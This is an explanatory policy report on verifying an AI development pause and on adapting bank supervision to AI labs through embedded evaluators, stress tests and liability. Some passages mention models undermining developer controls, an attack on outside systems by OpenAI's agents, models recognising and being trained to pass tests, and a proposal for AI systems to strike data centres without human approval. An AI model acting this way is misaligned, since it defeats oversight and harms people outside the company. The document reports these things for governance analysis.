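North Korea hid its violation for less time than Iraq did, but it still built nuclear weapons. In 1992, IAEA inspectors analysed samples from North Korea's plutonium plant and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in early 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

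The United States considered bombing the plant in 1994, but North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and a war might have killed hundreds of thousands of people. China opposed sanctions. The United States instead offered fuel oil and two power reactors, and North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

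Other governments thus had fourteen years between the first discrepancy and the first test, and the freeze shows that they made some use of that time. But they lacked a response that was strong enough to stop the programme and had consequences they were willing to accept.

### Gan's model of a pause in frontier AI

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a response window would last if two countries, one six months behind the other, agreed to stop improving their frontier AI models but continue safety research. The danger is that the follower secretly resumes development and overtakes the leader, which is still paused.

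The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work. At the start, diffusion accounts for 81 percent of its progress. A leader that stops leaves less and less to copy as the follower approaches, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

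*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month (0.106) and *u* is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research (about 4.4). This gives 16 months. The full model gives 12 because the follower's research speeds up along the way.

During the pause both countries keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so after 24 months the follower has 16 times as much compute and can do its own research four times as fast. The gap to the leader is still the same, and diffusion is no faster. In the simple formula, *u* falls to 1.1 and the catch-up time falls to 7 months. In the full model, the catch-up time falls to 5.74 months.

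A shorter catch-up time requires more monitoring. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it breaks out without an answer from the other. A country caught in time ends up in the race. If the chance of catching it in time is *p*, cheating does not pay as long as

1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5

so *p* must be at least 32 percent. Discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of *m* a month, which makes *p* equal to 1 − e^(−*mw*) when the follower needs *w* months to catch up. Deterrence therefore requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race.

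| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.89 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than bear the cost.

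Gan finds two ways to extend the pause. If the follower also has to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this, a pause becomes safer and therefore worth more to both countries, so they would cooperate until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, they would cooperate until at least month 31.8. The model no longer applies after that, because the 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, they never agree to pause.

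### How much depends on the inputs

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that treats them as judgements. The results are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery, the last date for cooperation falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The same happens if compute doubles every three months.

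The general result is more robust than the dates, because the catch-up time must shrink whatever the payoffs, as long as the follower's compute keeps growing and the leader's capability stays frozen. But the monitoring cost includes only resources, not the exposure of secrets, which Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle to inspection. Deterrence is also a modest standard here, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time at the minimum level of monitoring.

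When rivals are closer, there is less time to detect cheating and respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, the two countries could not start a pause. If they are also equal in capability, a cheater is ahead from the first day, so the outcome depends on how large a lead is decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes a year of full-speed progress, but there is no agreement if six months' progress is enough.

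The real follower may be closer to the leader than the baseline assumes. In the baseline, the follower's research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts the United States' share of world compute before a deal at 80 percent and China's at 8 percent. If China used its compute as well as the United States did, its research would run at about a third of the American speed under Gan's square-root rule. For followers in that range, cooperation ends between month 2.5 and month 8.

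### Plan A and its five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a much longer pause. The scenario, also called Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They halt AI progress in 2035, when AI systems match the best human experts, and resume it in 2040.

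Five years is more than three times as long as Gan's 18.9 months, but compute grows more slowly in this scenario. Forethought quotes compute growth of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040, which multiplies compute by 3 to 32 over five years. In Gan's model, threefold growth takes 10 months and 32-fold growth takes 30. Measured by compute alone, the five-year pause could therefore end well before Gan's limit or well after it. The other changes in Plan A shorten the time. Algorithms become public, and the rivals are much closer to equal, with the United States holding 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent by 2040.

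The planners rely on very fast detection to compensate. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says logs from the declared data centres would go online in real time for rival companies and governments to read. Hidden sites would remain a problem, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about such programmes.

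Forethought worries more about the declared chips. In Plan A, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled burst of AI-driven AI research about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Even immediate detection would then leave hardly any time to respond.

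Forethought would rather halt chip production and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable but points out that governments can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. Scher and colleagues discuss the more drastic option of dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this in their draft treaty because they want people to keep using today's AI.

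### How an agreement would end

A pause also needs a way to end without starting a race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies when it would end after achieving its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover members that want to leave early. Japan, for example, gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which lapsed two years later.

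Finke recommends that a cap on training compute last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it expire. Finke acknowledges that a fixed date lets companies prepare for the cap's end. If they stockpile chips in the meantime, they will resume competing at a faster pace than before the cap.

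Conditions that reflect the danger more accurately are harder to verify. Scher and colleagues suggest a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus among experts that the methods work. A country that is behind could refuse to accept that such a consensus exists, while the leading country might conclude too early that it does.

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The clause is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and Finke would omit it if no such country existed. The notice period helps the other members only if the departing state waits for it to end. In 2003, North Korea argued that it had already served 89 days of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 90-day notice period in 1993, and declared itself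 free of the treaty the next day.

### Restarting, sanctions and sabotage

In Gan's model, the response to a violation is to resume development. This threat is credible only if a government would rather race than stay paused while its rival advances. It would with Gan's payoffs of 1.0 for racing and 0.6 for waiting, but these assume that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. For the AI Futures Project's scenario, Gan puts the risk at 80 percent, and the leader would then rather keep waiting than race. Its threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research have lowered the risk, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A government that wants a pause because it fears catastrophe may therefore be unwilling to enforce the pause by racing.

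Sanctions carry less risk but usually work slowly, so they suit violations that leave plenty of time to respond, such as a refusal to register chips. Even well-aimed measures add little delay to a breakout that takes months. Gan estimates that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly what chip controls might do, would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving diffusion by keeping the leader's methods secret would lengthen it to 14.9 months.

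The remaining option is to attack the project itself, which could involve anything from cyberattacks to missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which relies on the threat of such attacks. This approach is appealing because it needs no treaty or inspectors. The largest data centres are few, easy to find and hard to protect, and a state has less reason to start a project it expects to lose before benefiting from it.

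The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks, because nuclear retaliation responds to an obvious attack, while sabotage has to come before the dangerous model exists. It also has to rely on evidence that satellites cannot provide. A state that fears sabotage can scatter or bury its chips. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more effort into its nuclear programme and hid it better. The 2025 attacks on Iran wrecked enrichment plants but left it unclear where the uranium was, and model weights are much easier to hide than uranium. An attack on American or Chinese soil could also start a war between nuclear powers.

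Plan A tries to make the threat less dangerous by having both countries agree on it in advance, under the name "mutually assured compute destruction". New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. As a cruder backup, the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build them in Canada, so that each side could seize or destroy the other's data centres without striking its home territory.

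Forethought doubts that a government would respond to a violation by destroying the other side's data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own, and by then the Americans might have copied their model weights elsewhere. To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which in Plan A make up most of the economy. The fear of retaliation that keeps both sides from attacking in a nuclear standoff would here keep the victim from punishing the violation.

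Kokotajlo answers that the response is deliberately drastic, because governments should not destroy data centres over a trade dispute. They would do it only to prevent something worse, and settle lesser quarrels by ordinary diplomacy. He concedes that they might be "too chicken" when a project is probably safe but possibly catastrophic. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no procedures for deciding such cases. Forethought suggests giving the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which could bomb data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, along with the human control over major military operations that, by Bessent's account, the two presidents agreed on in Shenzhen.

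## Supervision: the financial model of overseeing private firms

A government can only persuade, punish or attack a foreign rival that breaks an agreement, but companies on its own territory have to obey its orders. Banking has the most developed system for deciding which orders to give. Supervisors judge whether a firm is run soundly, whereas inspectors check whether it complies with a stated rule. Suppose a bank meets every capital requirement but has lent most of its money to property developers in one city. An inspector would have no violation to report, but a supervisor could tell the bank to lend elsewhere or hold more capital.

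Such discretion is useful when dangers change faster than legislators can write rules, which is why it appeals to people who want to oversee AI companies. But it depends on officials who notice problems and are willing to act on them.

### A bank supervisor's tools

A company needs a licence before it can take deposits from the public. The supervisor examines its owners, managers, business plan and starting capital, and can refuse the licence or withdraw it later. Supervisors rarely withdraw a large bank's licence, because closing the bank could start the panic they want to prevent.

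Capital requirements limit how much a bank can lend with a given amount of its owners' money. Under the 1988 rule, a bank multiplied each asset by a weight for its supposed risk, and its capital had to be at least 8 percent of the total. The table shows the amount of assets that 8 units of capital could support if a bank held only one kind of asset. The weight for mortgage securities came later, in a 2001 American rule and the second Basel accord.

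| Asset | Weight | Most the bank can hold | Loss that uses up the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100% | 100 | 8% |
| Home mortgages | 50% | 200 | 4% |
| Top-rated mortgage securities | 20% | 500 | 1.6% |
| Bonds of rich countries' governments | 0% | No limit | Depends on the amount |

A stress test estimates whether a bank's capital would survive a bad recession. The supervisor invents the recession, the bank supplies data about its loans and securities, and the supervisor's model calculates the result. For example, a bank with risk-weighted assets of 100 and capital of 7 might lose 9 on its loans in the scenario and earn 4 from other business, which would leave capital of 2. If the supervisor requires 4 at the end, the bank must find another 2, usually by selling shares or suspending dividends. Banks also run their own tests, which show supervisors how well managers understand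 their risks, as the law professor Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*.

At the largest banks, resident examiners work in the building all year and sit in on meetings. In 2012 about 110 of them, from two agencies, worked at JPMorgan Chase, but none sat with the investment unit whose London traders lost about $6 billion that year.

Supervisors also expect banks to check the statistical models they use to set prices and predict losses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends validating a model before its first use, comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, and monitoring it afterwards. It also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A bank that ignores the guidance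 faces no penalty for that alone, but supervisors can act if bad models make the bank unsafe.

Finally, large banks write plans for winding themselves up if they fail, so that customers can still reach their money and the government does not have to rescue the owners. In 2016 American regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight biggest banks. Swiss officials had a plan ready for Credit Suisse in March 2023, but instead used emergency powers to arrange its sale to UBS.

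### How banks met the rules while adding risk

Before 2008, a bank that held mortgages needed capital equal to 4% of their value. If it turned the mortgages into securities, sold them and bought top-rated mortgage securities for the same amount, it needed only 1.6%, even though it still depended on homeowners to repay. The sellers of these securities paid the agencies that rated them, and knew the agencies' models well enough to design securities that would just earn the top rating.

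Banks also moved loans to separate companies they had set up for the purpose. These companies borrowed for a few weeks at a time, and the bank promised to step in if lenders stopped lending. The rules required banks to hold little or no capital against such a short-term promise. By mid-2007 the American market for this kind of borrowing had reached about $1.2 trillion. When lenders withdrew that August, the banks bore most of the losses.

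The weights were meant to make the rule more accurate, but they gave banks something to optimise. *Bank Capital* (Asli Demirgüç-Kunt, Enrica Detragiache and Ouarda Merrouche, 2013) found that a cruder measure, capital divided by unweighted assets, predicted the share performance of large banks in the crisis better than the weighted ratio did. Regulators have since added a minimum for the crude ratio. A compute threshold for AI has a similar appeal, because it is hard to dispute even though it ignores much of what matters.

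Other risks grew outside the regulatory perimeter, the boundary around the firms and activities a regulator covers. Investment banks such as Lehman Brothers took no insured deposits, so bank supervisors did not oversee them. From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the five largest under a programme they could leave at any time. One of them, Bear Stearns, had more capital than the programme required when it collapsed in March 2008. The commission's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme that September and said the crisis had made clear that voluntary regulation does not work.

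Strict rules give firms a reason to operate outside the regulated sector. Barr (2025) names hedge funds, private lenders and life insurers bought by private equity firms as the current concerns in *Risks and Challenges for Bank Regulation and Supervision*, a speech he gave shortly before stepping down as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision. Supervisors can see some of this activity through the banks that lend to these firms. For example, a recent exploratory stress test found that large banks could lose a lot if their hedge fund clients failed.

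### The stress tests of 2009

In February 2009 the US government announced a test of the country's 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two thirds of the banking system's assets. Investors did not know which of them were solvent. In the harsher of two scenarios, house prices fell by 22 percent in 2009 and unemployment averaged 10.3 percent in 2010. To pass, a bank's common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, had to be at least 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010.

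Officials published the results for each bank on 7 May. They put the losses of all 19 at about $600 billion over two years and told ten banks to raise a total of about $75 billion, including $34 billion for Bank of America. By November nine of the ten had raised the money without new public funds. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, turned to the Treasury.

Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, found that investors had mostly guessed which banks would fall short but not by how much, and that share prices moved when the published figures showed the size of the shortfalls. Judge adds that officials could be rigorous because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, some of which it could use to rescue any bank that failed the test. Without such a fund, a supervisor who announces that a bank is weak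 may cause its collapse.

Europe's early stress tests used milder assumptions and had no common rescue fund behind them. Ireland's largest banks passed the July 2010 test, but the Irish government needed an international rescue that November, largely because of the country's banks. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and needed a bailout that October.

The American test therefore shows that a credible examination can help to end a panic, but not that regular tests prevent one, since the economy was also recovering for other reasons and no later test has been followed by a comparable crash. An earlier test failed badly at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which were still passing their regulator's published stress test shortly before the government took them over in 2008 and eventually provided about $190 billion in support. Barr attributes part of that failure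 to a model that the regulator had not kept up to date.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Everyday supervision seems to reduce risk. Each regional Federal Reserve Bank supervises the largest banks in its district more closely, so two similar banks can get different amounts of scrutiny depending on the size of the other banks in their districts. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared such banks in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* and found that the more closely watched banks held safer loans without growing more slowly or earning less.

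But supervisors can see a problem and still fail to stop it. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in 2020 and 2021 as technology start-ups deposited money, much of which it invested in long-term government-backed securities. These had low risk weights because the borrowers were almost certain to repay, but their market value fell when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let the bank exclude most of this loss from its capital. By the end of the year, the excluded loss was about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's capital.

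Its examiners had 31 unresolved criticisms on file when the bank failed, roughly three times the average for similar banks. In the summer of 2022 they began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which the bank would have promised improvements, but had not finished it by March 2023. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and the next morning they asked for another $100 billion. Barr says the examiners had highlighted both the interest rate risk and the uninsured deposits "but did not act with sufficient force". The Federal Reserve had earlier assigned too few examiners to the growing bank, and they had too little experience of large, complex institutions.

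A stress test would probably not have helped. The bank's first one was due in 2024, and the main test scenarios in those years assumed that interest rates would fall, as they usually do in a recession. As in North Korea, officials lacked a response that they were prepared to use in time.

### Standards without a treaty

Bank rules have spread widely without a treaty. The Basel Committee consists of 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, and its standards are not legally binding. Countries adopt them partly because their banks want to operate abroad. Barr warns that if the United States fails to adopt the latest standards, other countries will apply their own to American banks operating within their borders. Members also review each other's rules and publish the grades. Adoption is slow, however, and Barr said in February 2025 that the United States was the only major jurisdiction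 that had not finalised the last of the post-2008 rules.

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, applies more pressure. It writes recommendations, sends assessors to check whether countries follow them, and publishes lists of countries with serious failings. Banks elsewhere then become wary of customers from the listed countries. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by the IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimates that listing cuts the money flowing into a country by 7.6 percent of its GDP on average. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the recommendations, but many have passed the required laws and done little to enforce them.

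Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international body would certify countries whose AI regulation met a common standard, and its members would restrict trade in AI products and chips with the rest. China and the United States both belong to the Basel Committee and the Task Force, so they know this kind of arrangement. But the restrictions would put less pressure on China than on a small financial centre that cannot survive without foreign banks, because China can train models on its own chips, only more slowly. Basel's members also had decades of bank failures to learn from before they agreed on a minimum capital ratio.

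### The counterparts for AI

AI companies already face a rough version of several of these tools.

| Banking tool | Closest counterpart for AI in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | US government access to top models before release | No published criteria or licensing law |
| Capital requirement | None | Nothing absorbs a catastrophic loss |
| Stress test | Tests of dangerous capabilities and behaviour | No common scenario or pass mark |
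| Resident examiners | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No power to order changes |
| Rules for checking models | Companies' own safety frameworks | Bank guidance leaves out generative AI |
| Winding-up plan | Switching off a model on the company's servers | Does not reach copies elsewhere |

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the US government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. A bank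 that applies for a licence can read the criteria and challenge a refusal. The administration, by contrast, was still refusing to release information about its framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Congress could put such powers into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing system, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, but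 most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Bank supervisors' revised guidance on model risk covers older statistical and machine-learning models but excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". Bowman, Barr's successor at the Federal Reserve, defends the exclusion in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2026). She argues that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose and that new technology may need a different approach. Banks must choose their own controls in the meantime. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on the subject, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

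The exclusion matters for a bank that lets an AI agent move customers' money. It has little to do with catastrophic risk, because the guidance governs how banks use models and would not have applied to the companies that train them. In *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, Kelly, a former regulator, suggests a nonprofit body that would certify AI models for everyone. A central certifier bound to secrecy might be able to demand access to a developer's training data and algorithms, which a single bank cannot do. Kelly would still have each bank test how the model performs in its own business.

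### Evaluators inside the companies

The resident examiner is the idea taken most directly from banking. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, he cited bank supervisors as the precedent. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun receiving employee-like access.

Evaluators need to work inside AI companies because many dangers arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version could not have caught the attack on outside systems by OpenAI's agents, because the attack began much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether a company monitors its own use of a model or how it responds to warning signs.

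METR's six people at Anthropic have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as the company's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to the Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

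Even a short list of exceptions to disclosure can remove much of the evidence from a published assessment. In November METR published its assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, after about fifteen interviews and eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers could see the estimate, a pace about twice the historical rate with 1.3 or 3 times also possible, but not much of the basis for it.

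Access still allowed METR to correct the public picture. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic called it "plausible" in the private version that the true figure was higher. Outsiders know this only because METR read both versions.

METR's most critical work so far concerns the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by pursuing their own goals. Anthropic had claimed that this risk was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".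 Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. A bank supervisor who reached that view could order better monitoring by a set date, but METR could only publish its view.

OpenAI's arrangement, announced in November, is narrower. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing the company's own tests.

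Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors and is glad that OpenAI acted without being forced, but agrees that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

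Publication matters more for these evaluators than for bank examiners. A bank must act on an examiner's findings even though they are normally confidential. An AI evaluator can't compel a company to act, so it must rely on customers, investors and politicians to react to what it publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before anyone reveals them, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay is reasonable for a security hole, which attackers could use, but less so for a finding that the company's safety work is poor. Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under.

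Publication can also allow comparison between companies, as it did with the 2009 tests. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the AI agents they use internally. But like the investment banks' programme, the arrangement lasts only as long as the companies want it to.

### No agreed measure of loss

Bank supervision works with a quantity that everyone accepts. Losses on bad loans and the capital that absorbs them are both measured in money. Supervisors can argue about whether a bank needs a capital ratio of 8 percent or 12, but they know the requirement is there to cover losses.

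Nobody has such a unit for the harms people fear most from AI. A developer can count how often a model helps with a dangerous request in a test, but cannot convert the count into an expected number of deaths. A bank that predicts 2 percent of its 50,000 mortgages will default can check whether about 1,000 of them do. An AI company that rates its catastrophic risk as low cannot check its rating this way, because it will usually see no catastrophe whether the true chance is one in a hundred a year or one in a million. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* makes the related point that financial regulators have data on past crises and AI has no such history.

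AI also has no equivalent of bank capital, which covers losses from any cause and which owners can add to when a bank holds too little. A company that discovers its model could help start a pandemic can add filters or delay the release, but these measures only reduce the chance of harm and would not cover the losses if it happened.

Smaller harms fit the banking model much better. Insurers and courts can put a price on fraud, faulty medical advice or a damaged computer network, and a company could hold reserves against them. An AI supervisor could also act without knowing the exact chance of disaster. Bank supervisors use judgement to grade management and internal controls, and an AI supervisor could similarly order a company to monitor its agents better.

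### Liability and insurance as a substitute

If no regulator can measure the danger, the law could make developers pay for the damage they cause and leave them to decide how careful to be. Insurers would then charge careless companies more, as they do careless drivers. The SAFE AI Act would move in this direction by making developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions.

A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of financial loss is a weak deterrent when the possible damage exceeds the company's worth. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. A precaution that costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk would save the public $5 billion a year on average but the company at most $500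 million, so the company has no financial reason to take it.

Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse. If one in every 1,000 accidents of some kind would become that $10 trillion catastrophe, and $9 trillion of the damages could not be collected, the company would owe an extra $9 billion for each smaller accident. It would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But a court would have to estimate the one-in-1,000 chance, which brings back the problem of measurement, and the first accident might be the catastrophic one.

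Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized harms. Each American nuclear reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance, and after a worse accident all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total cover to about $16 billion. Sharing the losses gives operators a reason to watch one another. The law caps their liability above that amount, so the public bears the risk of the largest accidents. Insurers can also fail when many losses arrive together. The insurance group AIG had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage securities before 2008, and the US government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it.

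The market for AI insurance is immature. A report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker, found that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps in coverage.

### Capture, expertise and gaming

Supervisors may come to serve the firms they oversee, a problem known as capture. A 2009 review led by David Beim for the New York Fed found that examiners deferred too readily to banks. The danger is greater when firms can choose their supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and which Congress later abolished. State-chartered American banks offer a cleaner test, because federal and state examiners take turns examining the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded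 banks almost twice as often as state examiners did.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that embedded evaluators are worse placed than any bank examiner. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no money from the companies but uses their models for free, and Gyges traces some of its funding to a foundation whose main donors invest in Anthropic. METR, with about 35 employees, is far smaller than Anthropic, which can end the arrangement at any time.

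METR's severe review of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that its judgement is independent. Rules can also help. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Neither measure addresses Gyges's point about power. Banks' fees also fund many bank supervisors, but banks cannot stop paying when they dislike a finding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. The closest equivalent to the banking arrangement would be a compulsory levy on AI developers, with the regulator choosing the evaluators.

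Supervisors also know less than the people they supervise. INSEAD Knowledge expects this gap to be wider in AI than in finance and to grow. Government salaries make it worse, because the best engineers can earn many times more at a laboratory. But a supervisor can challenge a laboratory effectively without being able to build a frontier model, given enough knowledge to see when an explanation is weak and the authority to keep asking. Access can replace some expertise, because staff will often point an outsider to the problems, but it cannot replace all of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites the view of Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

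A firm that knows the test can prepare for it without becoming safer. The Federal Reserve long kept its stress-test models partly secret for this reason, but under legal pressure it announced in December 2024 that it would disclose more. Barr fears that banks will shift into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and that the models will become outdated because each update will need public consultation. AI developers could likewise train an AI model until it passes a known test, and the AI model may recognise the test.

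The usual reply is to keep tests secret and change them often. This is harder for AI, because a test run on the developer's own computers can leak the questions, and a company that fails a secret test will want to know why before it accepts a ban. Resident evaluators can partly solve this problem, because they can watch how the company trains a model and might notice if it were training for the test.
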